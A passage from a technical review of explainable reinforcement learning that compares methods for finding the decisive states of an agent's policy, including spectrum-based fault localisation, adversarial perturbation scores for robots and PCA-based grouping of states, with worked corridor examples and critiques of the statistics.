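| Breakout | 10 | 82 | 54 | 67 |
| BattleZone | 30 | 52 | 76 | 42 |
| DemonAttack | 20 | 90 | 95 | 84 |

In Alien and Boxing, the agent never regained half its original reward. In the other 21 games, SBFL always beat the random ranking when compared by the number of states in which the agent used the original policy. When compared by the number of steps, it did no better than random in seven of those games, including BattleZone and DemonAttack. A DemonAttack agent that follows the original policy on 95% of its steps has hardly been simplified, even if those steps cover few states. In those seven games, SBFL seems to have picked out common states, much as frequency ranking does. The evidence that SBFL finds decisive states is strong for CartPole and Krull but weak for about a third of the Atari games.

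Pouget and colleagues also plot their curves in a way that slightly favours SBFL. At each point they report the best of the four formulas, whereas the random baseline gets a single ranking. If four rankings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the four would look better by about one standard error by chance. They also carry the best result so far forward along the curve, because restoring more states sometimes lowers the return. This is fair if the goal is to find a good pruned policy, but it hides the dips, which show that states interact. Neither choice could produce a gap as wide as CartPole's 6% against 46%.

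The method failed in Boxing because 75% of the states that the pruned policy met had never come up during ranking. A pruned policy takes the default action in such states, so it differs from the original policy even when every ranked state is restored. In Boxing it regained only 30% of the return. Pouget and colleagues suggest ranking for longer, using a coarser abstraction, or letting the original policy act in unseen states.

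Pouget and colleagues also used the ranking to compare a good CartPole policy with one whose training they had stopped early, at an average return of 97. The two policies chose the same action 80% of the time in the top 10% of states by Tarantula score, compared with about 64% overall. They disagreed more in the most frequently visited states than they did overall. Pouget and colleagues conclude that the weaker policy had already learned the important decisions but lacked the fine tuning. However, the right push may be obvious when the pole is about to fall, in which case the agreement reflects easy states as much as important ones.

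### What changes with the abstraction and the default

A ranking that fails with one abstraction can work with a better one. In the earlier version of the paper, the Breakout agent never reached 90% with the general-purpose shrunken screens. When Pouget and colleagues kept only the positions of the ball and paddle, rounded to the nearest ten pixels, the agent reached 90% while following the original policy on 51% of its steps.

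The gain was smaller with the later agents. Regaining half the return took 41% of steps with the ball-and-paddle states and 54% with the shrunken screens. This was 40% of the ball-and-paddle states and 10% of the shrunken screens, but those percentages refer to different collections of states, so only the percentages of steps can be used to compare the two abstractions.

Changing the default from "repeat the previous action" to a random action usually made pruning harder. In Breakout, the policy now had to act in 37% of states and on 95% of steps to regain 90% of the return. Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid, which had reached 90% before, no longer did. In Pong, regaining half the return took 64% of steps instead of 33%. Pruning became easier in some tasks. In Phoenix, the share of steps needed to reach 90% fell by 26 percentage points. In MiniGrid, the share needed to regain half the return fell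 from 49% to 25%, perhaps because an agent that repeats a turn spins on the spot.

These shifts are so large that a list of "important states" means little without the default action used to produce it. A random action disturbs steady movement as well as changes of direction, which means many more decisions need protecting.

### Overriding one step and leaving the rest alone

McNamee and Chockler replace the correlations of SBFL with the direct comparison described earlier, between the policy's action at one step and a random one. In symbols, the effect of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

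$$
C(s_t,a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\text{rand}}}\bigl[V_{\pi,a'_t}(s_0)\bigr],
$$

where $V_{\pi,a}(s_0)$ is the expected discounted return from the start of the run with action $a$ at step $t$. The formula has an obvious causal meaning and avoids the puzzle of direction, since a positive value always means that the policy's action was better than chance. It also needs no threshold for success.

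McNamee and Chockler tested the method on twenty MiniGrid mazes in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into lava, using pruned policies and both scales. It performed comparably to SBFL, with no overall improvement. They present the work as preliminary and argue for the method mainly because it is more direct and easier to interpret.

Lava grids are an easy test for a method that overrides one step at a time. A random step beside lava can end the run at once, so many important decisions matter individually. The method should do worse where the agent gets a second chance, as at C and D in the corridor. McNamee and Chockler suggest using PC and FCI, algorithms that infer a causal graph from data, to find combinations of actions or of avoided actions, but they did not try them.

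### Small disturbances chosen by an adversary

A random replacement action may be far from any mistake the agent would make. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations, where the usual error is an action slightly different from the expert's. Its score, SCRIM, measures the damage that the worst small error could do.

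A second network, the adversary, learns by trial and error to add a disturbance $\delta$ to the robot's action. The disturbance must stay within a bound $\epsilon$ in each direction of movement. A critic, trained alongside it, estimates $\bar{Q}(s,a)$, which is higher the more likely the task is to fail after action $a$ in state $s$. The ideal score compares the expert's action $\pi_E(s)$ with the worst action nearby:

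$$
C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j} \bar{Q}\bigl(s, \pi_E(s)+\delta\bigr) - \bar{Q}\bigl(s, \pi_E(s)\bigr).
$$

In practice, the trained adversary's disturbance replaces the exact maximum. When a robot picks up a hammer, the score peaks while the gripper is lining up with the handle, just before it makes contact. A small misalignment at that point causes a bad grip.

To test the scores, Ciftci and colleagues let the adversary act only at high-scoring steps. In a task of stacking one cube on another, attacking the top 5% of steps cut the success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the same share of random steps. In the hammer task, attacking 10% of steps cut it by 20 points when the steps were high-scoring and by 1 point when they were random. Random noise of the same size as the attack, applied at the high-scoring steps, lowered success by 0 to 3 points across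 four tasks. A state can therefore be very sensitive to errors in one direction and barely affected by errors in most others, and a ranking based on random actions averages the effects of all these directions.

Having the robots practise high-scoring states more often also raised average success over the four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. Weighting states instead by the gap between the best and the average action value gave 46%. That gap is similar to the common measure that failed to distinguish turns from straights in the corridor. On real robots, success rose from 56% to 76% for cube stacking and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape on a hook, though with only 25 trials per condition.

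This method relies on a learned critic, which may be wrong. When the adversary and critic were taken from halfway through training, attacks on "critical" steps did no more damage than attacks on random steps in three of the four tasks. SBFL needs no such network, and its errors come from sampling, so more runs reduce them.

SCRIM also shows that scoring states one at a time may reveal little about the combined effect of many small errors. Random noise at every step cut the stacking robot's success rate from 72% to 24%, while the same noise at only the highest-scoring 5% of steps cut it by 1 percentage point. Most of the harm from random noise therefore does not come from the highest-scoring states. This does not prove that the errors compound. If the 48-point loss were spread evenly over all steps, 5% of them would account for 2.4 points, and the difference between 2.4 points and 1 is too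 small to detect in 100 trials.

### What a single score keeps of a joint effect

All three methods give each state a single score, but they differ in what happens in the rest of the run. McNamee and Chockler leave every other decision unchanged. Ciftci and colleagues train their critic on runs in which the adversary also acts at later steps. Pouget and colleagues mutate other states at random, so their scores include some joint effects.

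To see how, let $v(T)$ again be the expected return when only the states in $T$ are normal. The average effect of keeping state $s$ normal, at mutation rate $\mu$, is

$$
e_\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}_T\bigl[v(T\cup\{s\}) - v(T)\bigr],
$$

where each other state is in $T$ with probability $1-\mu$. In the corridor, keeping C normal matters only if A and B are normal and D is mutated, so $e_\mu(C) = (1-\mu)^2\mu$. At a rate of 0.2 this is 0.128. Mutating C alone would have shown nothing, but among random mutations it sometimes coincides with the loss of its backup.

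Averaging the average effect $e_\mu(s)$ evenly over all mutation rates from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. For C, the integral of $(1-\mu)^2\mu$ is 1/12, as before. An experiment at one fixed rate measures the effect only at that rate. If $k$ states are alternatives for the same job, overriding one of them matters only when the other $k-1$ are mutated too, which happens with probability $\mu^{k-1}$. With four alternatives and a rate of 0.2, that is one run in 125. Low rates therefore miss large sets of backups. High rates miss long chains of necessary decisions, because at least one other decision in the chain is almost always mutated.

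SBFL's counts also differ from this average in that they include only runs that visited the state. The agent reaches D only after missing the turn at C. Among runs that reach D, the pass rate is 100% with D normal and 0% with D mutated, a bigger difference than for any other state in the corridor. Across all runs, the average effect of D is only 0.128, the same as C's. The difference in pass rates measures how much the decision at D matters once the agent faces it, while the average effect measures how much it matters to the agent's overall success.

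A ranking made at a mutation rate of 0.2 comes from runs where about 80% of new states are normal, but the pruned-policy test uses it to choose which states to restore when most are mutated. A decision that is valuable when neighbouring states are normal may be worthless when most are mutated. This is one plausible reason why the return sometimes falls as more states are restored.

Single-state losses can, in one special sense, add up exactly to a joint effect. Ciftci and colleagues use a known identity, the performance difference lemma, to justify their score. For runs that end, without discounting, it reads

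$$
J(\pi)-J(\pi_M) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t Q^{\pi_M}\bigl(s_t,\pi(s_t)\bigr)-Q^{\pi_M}\bigl(s_t,\pi_M(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].
$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_M$ is the policy with the states in $M$ mutated, and $Q^{\pi_M}(s,a)$ is the return still to come after action $a$ in $s$ if $\pi_M$ acts from then on. The total loss equals the sum of the losses at each step of an *original* run, provided each loss is calculated as if the mutated policy acts afterwards. If C and D are both mutated, the whole loss of 1 is assigned to C and none to D, because the original run never reaches D. The sum is correct, but it doesn't show that D belongs to the group. All the terms must also be recalculated for each different mutated set.

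A list of single-state scores cannot show which states act together. Suppose every run visits four states, W, X, Y and Z, and fails if W and X are both mutated or if Y and Z are. In a second task, the pairs are W with Y and X with Z. By symmetry, all four states have the same expected counts in both tasks, so Ochiai, Tarantula, Zoltar and Wong-II give the same ranking for both tasks, even though the necessary groups are different.

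Effects can also cancel. If either of two overrides alone makes a run fail but both together let it succeed, then at a mutation rate of 1/2 each state has an average effect of zero.

In both cases, the runs contain enough information to identify which states act together. In the first task, every run with W and X mutated fails, while runs with W and Y mutated pass unless the mutated states include another pair that causes failure. Adding up the counts for each state separately loses this information. Levin and Chockler start from the same kind of runs but keep the record of which states were mutated together and extract groups from it.

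## Extracting groups by principal component analysis, step by step

Levin and Chockler assume that in complex environments no single state matters much. If so, all single-state scores are small, and more runs only measure them more precisely. The decisions that matter together may follow one another or lie far apart in a run. The assumption fails at A and B in the corridor, but the method does not depend on it. The method requires only that states which matter together also appear together in runs that go unusually well or badly.

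The algorithm samples runs with random overrides, turns each run into a list of weighted states, and uses PCA to find states whose weights vary together. It then tests each resulting group by running the agent. The paper dates from November 2023 and was accepted at XAI4DRL, a 2024 workshop on explaining deep reinforcement learning. The account below uses the corrected formula for the weights from a revision later in 2024.

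### Sampling two suites of runs

Levin and Chockler, like Pouget and colleagues, decide whether to mutate a state when the agent first reaches it, but they keep the same assignment of normal and mutated states for $\tau$ runs. A state that first appears in the third run is marked as normal or mutated then and stays that way for the remaining runs. The output is one set of states and the average return over the $\tau$ runs. Averaging guards against lucky runs, so $\tau = 1$ is enough if nothing is random.

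The algorithm repeats this procedure $N$ times at a high mutation rate and $N$ times at a low one. The two rates add up to 1, for example 0.8 and 0.2.

- The "+" suite has the high rate, so the agent takes the default action in most states. If it succeeds anyway, the algorithm records the *normal* states it met. Those few decisions were enough for success, so the recorded set contains a sufficient group.
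- The "−" suite has the low rate, so the agent mostly follows its policy. If it fails, the algorithm records the *mutated* states it met. Overriding those few decisions was enough to ruin the run, so the recorded set contains a necessary group.

In both suites, the algorithm keeps the smaller part of the assignment, which has fewer states that made no difference. It discards the failures of the "+" suite and the successes of the "−" suite. The experimenter defines success separately for each environment.

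In the corridor example, the mutation rate affects both how many outcomes are recorded and how informative they are. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, 1,000 runs in each suite would yield about 14 successes to record in the "+" suite and 386 failures in the "−" suite. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected numbers rise to 102 and 698, but the sets become less informative because the bystanders E and F would each appear in 40% of the recorded successes, compared with 20% before. These figures, like the other worked examples below, are new calculations.

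If a task needs ten particular decisions and the default gets each of them wrong, only about one run in ten million succeeds at a mutation rate of 0.8. The experimenter can then lower the mutation rate of the "+" suite towards 0.5 or count a lower return as a success.

### From weighted words to weighted states

A recorded set mixes the states that mattered with bystanders, and some recorded runs went better than others. Levin and Chockler deal with both by adapting TF-IDF, a formula from text analysis for how characteristic a word is of a document. The name stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque (2025), in *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*, define it as

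$$
\text{TF-IDF} = n_{ij}\,\log\frac{d}{b_i},
$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in document $j$, $d$ is the number of documents, and $b_i$ is the number of documents that contain the word. Karen Spärck Jones proposed the logarithmic factor in 1972 because the commonest words in a document, such as "the", reveal little about its content. If a word occurs three times in a document and only 10 of 1,000 documents contain it, its weight there is $3 \log 100 \approx 13.8$. A word that occurs in all 1,000 documents has weight $\log 1 = 0$, however often it occurs.

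In the adapted version, a recorded set is the document and a state is the word. A state can occur only once in a set, so there is nothing to count within a document. The return takes the place of the count. For a state $s$ in a recorded set $K$, the weight is

$$
w(s,K) = \frac{R(K)^2 - T}{\log_\delta\bigl(C(s)+\delta\bigr)},
$$

and for a state outside the set it is 0. $R(K)$ is the average return of the set, rescaled so that the lowest return in the suite becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. $T$ is 0 in the "+" suite and 1 in the "−" suite. $C(s)$ is the number of recorded sets in the suite that contain $s$, and $\delta$ is a number above 1 that the experimenter chooses.

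Suppose $\delta = 2$ and a state appears in six recorded sets, so the denominator is $\log_2 8 = 3$. In a "+" set with a rescaled return of 0.9, the state's weight is $0.81/3 = 0.27$. In a "−" set with a rescaled return of 0.2, it is $(0.04 - 1)/3 = -0.32$. A large positive weight means the state was normal when a heavily mutated agent did well, and a large negative weight means it was mutated when a lightly mutated agent did badly.

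Because the return is squared, the weighting separates excellent from middling successes much more sharply than it separates complete from partial failures. In the "+" suite, a set with a rescaled return of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as the best set, while in the "−" suite, a set with the same return counts three quarters as much as the worst set.

In the first version of the paper, from 2023, the numerator was $C(s)\,R(K)^2 - T$. This expression does not depend on whether the state belongs to the set, and in the "−" suite it subtracts 1 even for states outside the set. Readers of that version should use the revised formula.

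The denominator damps states that turn up in many sets. An agent passes through some states in nearly every run, and these get into many recorded sets by chance. But a state may also be common because it is vital, as A and B are in the corridor, where every successful run needs both. Ordinary TF-IDF would give them a weight of exactly 0 in the "+" suite. Levin and Chockler want to reduce the weight of common states less drastically, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the reduction. The table gives the factor $1/\log_\delta(C+\delta)$ by which the formula multiplies the numerator:

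| Recorded sets containing the state | $\delta = 2$ | $\delta = 10$ | $\delta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The factor never reaches 0, and with a large $\delta$ it hardly distinguishes rare states from fairly common ones.

Sheridan and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, ordinary TF-IDF is closely related to Fisher's exact test, which can assess whether a word is unusually concentrated in one document. Their result does not extend to the adapted formula, which changes both of TF-IDF's factors. Levin and Chockler offer the adapted formula as a heuristic, without a derivation. Like TF-IDF, it ignores order, so a recorded set does not show which of two states the agent met first.

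### Which states vary together

The weights form a matrix with one row for each state and one column for each recorded set. Machine-learning software usually treats columns as variables, as Sheridan and colleagues note, so an experimenter may first have to transpose the matrix to put the states in columns. Otherwise PCA finds combinations of recorded sets instead of combinations of states.

PCA starts from the covariance of each pair of states. Write $w_{ik}$ for the weight of state $i$ in the $k$-th recorded set, $\bar w_i$ for its average over all $n$ sets, and

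$$
\Sigma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\,(w_{ik}-\bar w_i)(w_{jk}-\bar w_j).
$$

The covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ is positive if the two weights tend to be above their averages in the same sets, and negative if one tends to be above its average when the other is below. When $i = j$, it is the variance of that state's weight. The values $\Sigma_{ij}$ form the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

The task with states W, X, Y and Z, which defeated the single-state scores, makes a convenient example. Every run visits all four states and fails if W and X are both mutated or if Y and Z are. At a mutation rate of 0.2, about 8% of runs fail. Among every 49 failures, the expected numbers of recorded sets are:

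| Mutated states in the failed run | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| W and X only | 16 |
| Y and Z only | 16 |
| Three of the four states | 16 (4 for each choice of three) |
| All four states | 1 |

If a failure has a rescaled return of 0, each state's weight is $-1$ in the sets that contain it, times a damping factor that is the same for all four. Leaving out that common factor, the covariance matrix, with the states in the order W, X, Y, Z, is

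$$
\Sigma \approx
\begin{pmatrix}
0.242 & 0.160 & -0.167 & -0.167\\
0.160 & 0.242 & -0.167 & -0.167\\
-0.167 & -0.167 & 0.242 & 0.160\\
-0.167 & -0.167 & 0.160 & 0.242
\end{pmatrix}.
$$

W has a positive covariance with its partner X and a negative one with Y and Z. The overrides were independent, so every pair would have zero covariance across *all* runs. The covariances arise because the algorithm keeps only the failed runs. A failed run that lacks W or X must contain both Y and Z, since otherwise it would have passed. In larger environments, covariance also arises when two states lie on the same route, whether or not their decisions matter.

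PCA then looks for the weighted combination of states that varies most from one recorded set to the next. A combination is a list of coefficients $a$, one for each state, and its variance is $a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma a$. Larger coefficients would always give a larger variance, so their squares must add up to 1. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the condition that the best combination satisfies:

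$$
\Sigma a = \lambda a .
$$

A list $a$ with this property is an eigenvector of the matrix, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the variance of the combination. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component. Each later component has the largest variance among combinations that are uncorrelated with all the earlier components. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of the variances of all the states.

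In the example, the first component has coefficients of ½ for W and X and −½ for Y and Z. It accounts for about 0.735 of the total variance of 0.966, or 76%. If the necessary pairs were W with Y and X with Z instead, the coefficients would be ½ for W and Y and −½ for X and Z. The components therefore distinguish the two tasks and show which states are partners.

Jolliffe and Cadima's analysis of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal shows how to read coefficients. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance. All its coefficients have the same sign, so it describes the overall size of a tooth. The second accounts for 16.7%. Its coefficients are negative for the three measures of length and positive for the six of height and width, so it describes shape. Multiplying every coefficient in a component by −1 gives an equally valid solution. The opposite signs of W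 and Y are therefore meaningful, but it is arbitrary that W is the positive one.

### The three matrices

Levin and Chockler apply PCA to three matrices: one with the sets of the "+" suite, one with those of the "−" suite, and one, "+−", with both side by side. The separate matrices suit groups that show up mainly in one kind of run. In the joined matrix, a state that helps when normal and hurts when mutated has positive weights in some columns and negative weights in others, so its variance is high. Two such states also have a high covariance, because their weights are positive only in "+" sets and negative only in "−" sets.

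Joining the suites can also let PCA detect states that are present in every set of one suite. In the corridor's "+" suite, A and B belong to every recorded set and all successes have the same return, so their weights never change. PCA works with differences from the average, so it gives them coefficients of 0. In the joined matrix their weights vary, because the "−" columns contain zeros and negative numbers.

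Levin and Chockler describe PCA as starting from standardised data, which means subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. But a state has the same damping factor in every set of a suite, so in a one-suite matrix the division cancels that factor exactly and $\delta$ has no effect. Standardising also gives a state that appears in two sets as much variance as one that appears in two hundred. Jolliffe and Cadima advise standardising when variables have different units. The weights here all have the same unit, and an experimenter who wants the damping to work should subtract the averages but not divide by the standard deviations.

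The number of recorded sets limits how much PCA can find. With $n$ sets, at most $n-1$ components have any variance, so the corridor's 14 successes could give no more than 13, however many states there were. Jolliffe and Cadima report that when variables far outnumber observations, a sample's components are sometimes very different from the population's. Atari games have so many abstract states that they can easily outnumber the recorded sets in this way.

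### Cutting groups out of components

Each component usually has a nonzero coefficient for every state, but a useful group should be small. Levin and Chockler therefore take the first $\sigma$ components of each matrix and form a group from each component by keeping the states with the largest absolute coefficients. The parameter $\eta$ is the fraction of all states kept in each group. For example, with 5,000 abstract states and $\eta = 0.01$, each group has 50 states. Three matrices with $\sigma = 20$ would yield 60 groups.

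A higher $\sigma$ produces more candidates, but later components have less variance and are more likely to reflect noise. A higher $\eta$ makes the cut less likely to leave out an essential member, but it also lets in more nonessential states. The extracted groups are all the same size, although the real ones may not be. In the corridor, the necessary group {A} has one state and {C, D} has two.

Taking absolute values makes sense to the extent that the overall sign of a component is arbitrary, but it also discards the differences in sign within the component, which are not arbitrary. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, all four coefficients have the same absolute value, so a group of two could be W and Y as easily as W and X. A group of four would contain both necessary pairs but would not show that they are separate.

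The "sparse" versions of PCA that Jolliffe and Cadima review also simplify components, by limiting the coefficients so that many are exactly 0. In one study of air pressure at 1,008 points in the Northern Hemisphere, this lowered the first component's share of the variance from 21% to 17% but confined its pattern to the Atlantic. Applied to states, such a method could set the size of each group from the data, so the experimenter would not need to fix $\eta$. It would still need a rule for separating positive from negative coefficients.

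### Ranking the groups by return

A large eigenvalue means that a group's weights vary a lot, but not necessarily that its decisions earn much reward. Levin and Chockler therefore test each group by running a pruned policy in which only that group's states are normal, and then rank the groups from highest to lowest average return. They do this separately for each of the three matrices, and call the resulting rankings "cluster+", "cluster−" and "cluster+−".

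The test measures sufficiency, even for groups that come from failures. In the corridor, {C, D} is a necessary group, but an agent that keeps only those two decisions walks past A into the wall and scores 0. A necessary group can rank high only if keeping it alone also earns reward.

To compare their rankings with those of Pouget and colleagues, they start with every state mutated and restore one group at a time, beginning with the best. Groups can overlap, since a state may have a large coefficient in several components. Restoring a second group of 50 states may therefore add fewer than 50 new ones. If $\sigma = 20$ and $\eta = 0.01$, restoring all the groups of one matrix brings back at most 20% of the states.

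### The state encoder and the number of runs

The encoder is the same thing as the abstraction function. Levin and Chockler use no encoder in MiniGrid, and for Atari games they use the same kind of shrunken, greyscale screens as Pouget and colleagues. They expect the method to become faster and better the more the encoder simplifies the environment, as long as it keeps the important information.

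States must recur even more often for the method to identify groups than to identify single states, because two states can show a covariance only if the agent meets both in the same runs. If two states each appear independently in one run out of ten and the mutation rate is 0.2, both are present and mutated in only 4 of every 10,000 runs, and the "−" suite records only those that fail. A coarser encoder merges similar screens, so each abstract state recurs more often. An encoder that is too coarse also merges states that need different decisions, and the algorithm can then only mutate them together.

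Levin and Chockler think an encoder based on meaningful features would probably work significantly better than greying and shrinking. In Breakout, such features could again be the positions of the ball and the paddle. Levin and Chockler suggest learning the features automatically and mention CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with descriptions. Meaningful features would also make the groups easier to read, because a member could be "ball low, paddle to its left" instead of a grid of 252 grey values.

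The runs take up most of the computing time. Sampling takes $2N\tau$ runs, and testing takes $3\sigma m$ more if each group gets $m$ runs. For example, with $N = 1{,}000$, $\tau = 5$, $\sigma = 20$ and $m = 50$, the total is 13,000 runs, of which 10,000 are for sampling. Pouget and colleagues took about half an hour to rank the states of a typical Atari game, with runs capped at 600 steps. Their table of settings lists 1,000 runs per game, but their text gives 500, so each run took roughly two or four seconds. At that speed, 13,000 runs would take between 7 and 14 hours on one machine. The assignments are independent, so several machines can share the work.

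PCA adds little to this. With 10,000 abstract states, the covariance matrix has 100 million entries, but there is no need to compute it. Jolliffe and Cadima show that singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, gives the same components when applied to the centred data matrix. For 1,000 recorded sets, that matrix has 10 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. Changing $\delta$, $\sigma$ or $\eta$ requires only a new analysis and new tests of the groups. Changing the policy, the default action, the encoder or the mutation rate requires sampling both suites again.

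## What the group method found, and where it can go wrong

Levin and Chockler tested their method in MiniGrid and on Atari games. They measured how quickly the return recovered as they restored states, and compared "cluster+", "cluster−" and "cluster+−" with SBFL, frequency ranking and a random ranking. The return recovered fastest with the groups in some games but not in others.

### Results in MiniGrid and Atari games

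In Bowling, all three cluster rankings beat SBFL. "Cluster−" reached 80% of the original return before frequency ranking did, but frequency ranking reached 95% first. This may be because the groups contain only states with large coefficients. Once all of those states are restored, any further gain has to come from ordinary decisions outside the groups, which frequency ranking continues to restore as it moves down the full list. The tables of Pouget and colleagues cover 23 Atari games but not Bowling, so there is no earlier SBFL result to compare with this one.

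In Krull, "cluster+" did best when measured by the share of steps on which the agent follows its original policy. Levin and Chockler infer that some states in Krull matter only collectively. This is plausible, but the weighting formula alone could produce the same advantage. It gives less weight to states that appear in many recorded sets, so the groups tend to contain rarer states. Restoring the original policy in rare states adds few steps to that share, whether or not their decisions work together.

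Results on Krull are also noisy. SBFL's pruned policy had to follow the original on 35% of its steps to regain 90% of the return, and Pouget and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±21 percentage points. It needed 75 ± 12% of the states. If the cluster rankings vary as much, even a 20-point gap between two curves could be due to chance.

A pruned policy is not enough to show that states matter only as a group, because when nearly all of the policy is mutated, even A and B in the corridor look worthless individually. An experimenter would have to restore the group's states one at a time and all together, then mutate them one at a time and all together while leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. For a group of 50 states and 50 runs per test, this takes about 5,100 runs.

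In the other environments the results were mixed. The best variant changed from game to game, so someone with a new agent doesn't know in advance which to trust. Picking the best of the three afterwards also makes the method look slightly better than it is, as it does with the four SBFL formulas. The random baseline orders single states, so comparing against it doesn't show whether the method's groups do better than random groups of the same size.

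### The corridor under PCA

We know the true groups in the corridor, so we can compare them with what the algorithm extracts. The corridor figures below are new illustrative calculations and do not come from Levin and Chockler's paper. The mutation rates are 0.8 and 0.2, the return is 1 or 0, and there is no damping. A recorded state therefore has weight 1 in the "+" suite and −1 in the "−" suite. The joined matrix has equal numbers of sets from each suite. The weights are centred but not standardised, because standardising would require dividing by zero for A and B in the "+" suite.

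| Covariance | "+" suite | "−" suite | Joined matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −0.215 | +0.430 |
| C and D | −0.247 | +0.062 | −0.013 |
| B and F | 0 | +0.043 | +0.126 |

These covariances, with those of the other pairs, give the following first components:

| First component | A | B | C | D | E | F | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+" suite | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
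| "−" suite | 0.71 | −0.69 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.17 | 55% |
| Joined matrix | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 61% |

In the "+" suite, the weights of A and B never vary, so their coefficients are 0 in every component. C appears in 5/9 of the successes and D in the other 4/9, because an agent that leaves at C never reaches D. The first component gives C and D opposite signs, and the next two consist of the irrelevant states E and F. With groups of two, "cluster+" therefore restores C, D, E and F but never A and B, the two turns the agent needs.

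PCA misses A and B completely only because every success earns the same reward. In MiniGrid, the reward for reaching the goal falls from 1 towards 0.1 as the agent takes longer, so the weights of vital states rise and fall together from one success to the next, and PCA can detect these states.

In the "−" suite, 52% of the failures happen at A, 41% at B and 7% at C and D. The first component contrasts A with B. C and D, the true pair, dominate the third component, whose eigenvalue of 0.156 is just below the 0.160 of a component made up of E alone. With the 386 failures expected from 1,000 runs, the sampling error in the covariance between these two components is about 0.008, twice the gap between their eigenvalues. A real experiment would therefore often find components that mix E with C and D.

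The joined matrix does much better. The three largest coefficients in its first component belong to A, B and C, which form a sufficient group. However, the link between C and D doesn't show up, because they are alternatives in successes but work together in failures, and these relationships have opposite signs that nearly cancel.

The good result also depends on having equal numbers of successful and failed sets. Combining the 14 successes and 386 failures expected from 1,000 runs per suite changes the covariance of A and B from +0.430 to −0.133, and the leading group of three becomes {A, B, F}, which does not get the agent out. Collecting 386 successes would take nearly 27,000 runs. Giving each success more weight requires fewer runs, but it also magnifies the sampling error in those 14 sets.

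### Selecting runs by their outcome

A and B have a strong negative covariance among the failures because the algorithm records only runs that failed, as with W and Y in the earlier example. Statisticians call this Berkson's bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) gives the classic case, in which risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear negatively associated in a sample restricted to hospital patients. A patient without one risk factor probably has another that led to their admission.

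Choosing the overrides at random deals with confounding, where a common cause links two variables, but it does not prevent the selection bias introduced by recording only failures. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (2026) distinguishes confounding from bias due to how cases get into the sample, and warns that dealing with the first leaves the second in place.

Selection can cause errors, but Levin and Chockler's method needs it, because without it the covariances would contain no information about the outcome. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) interprets Berkson's paradox as an interaction among three variables, the two causes and the selection that depends on both. Its example is a dataset of film stars, who are included if they are talented enough or attractive enough. In recorded runs, the sign of a covariance therefore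 contains information about how two decisions combine. Among failures, a negative sign suggests that overriding either decision was enough to cause failure, and a positive sign suggests that both overrides were needed. Among successes, the signs refer to keeping decisions instead of overriding them, so C and D, which can replace each other, have a negative covariance.

The size of a covariance is a poorer guide, because it depends heavily on how often each kind of failure occurs. {C, D} is as necessary as {A} or {B}, but at a mutation rate of 0.2 both its members are mutated in only 4% of assignments. All the members of a group of five would be mutated together in about 3 assignments out of 10,000, so the group would hardly affect the first components.

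States that the agent never reached also distort the covariances. If the run ends at A, the agent never reaches F or B, so neither can be in the recorded set. F therefore has a covariance of +0.043 with B, although the decision at F never matters. The covariance between C and D, which are real partners, is only +0.062. The early end of the run also accounts for part of the covariance between A and B. If the algorithm had assigned a status to every state and recorded all the mutated ones, whether or not the agent reached them, the covariance between A and B would be −0.165 instead of −0.215.

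This second problem is easy to fix. A program can compute each state's status from a random seed and a fixed code for the state, which determines the status even if the agent never reaches that state. F then has no covariance with B. However, each recorded set will contain more bystanders, possibly thousands in a large game.

### From components to groups

*Super-sparse principal component analyses for high-throughput genomic data* (2010) warns that PCA "is not simply a clustering method". Levin and Chockler ignore the signs of the coefficients, so their method groups {A, B} from the "−" suite, whose coefficients have opposite signs, in the same way as {C, D}, whose coefficients have the same sign.

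Keeping the signs requires no extra work. If we split each component into its positive and negative members and ignore coefficients below 0.2, the first component of the "−" suite gives {A} and {B}, and the third gives {C, D} and {A, B}. The list then includes all three smallest necessary groups, along with some that are not minimal.

PCA also requires the coefficient lists of different components to be orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching coefficients add up to zero, but real groups need not satisfy this. The corridor's two sufficient groups, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, share two states, so PCA cannot return both as separate components with equal positive coefficients. In the joined matrix, the first component has only positive coefficients, so every later component must have both positive and negative ones. The second component mainly contrasts C with D, and the third mainly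 contrasts A with B.

Whether the method succeeds can depend on the fixed group size. From the joined matrix, it picks {A, B} as the group of two, which earns 0, and {A, B, C} as the group of three, which earns 1.

A few exceptional runs can also dominate the analysis. Jolliffe and Cadima note that PCA is sensitive to outliers, and the weighting formula makes this worse by squaring the return. Before damping, a state in the best success of a suite has a weight of 1, while a state in an ordinary success with a rescaled return of 0.3 has a weight of 0.09. Variance squares these differences again, so the best success can count roughly as much as 120 ordinary ones. The leading group may then consist of the states that were typical of that run.

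The number of states matters as well. Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021), in *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, review a result for very large datasets in which one real component stands out from uniform noise:

$$
R^2 = \frac{\max(\omega^2 - c,\,0)}{\omega^2 + c\,\omega}.
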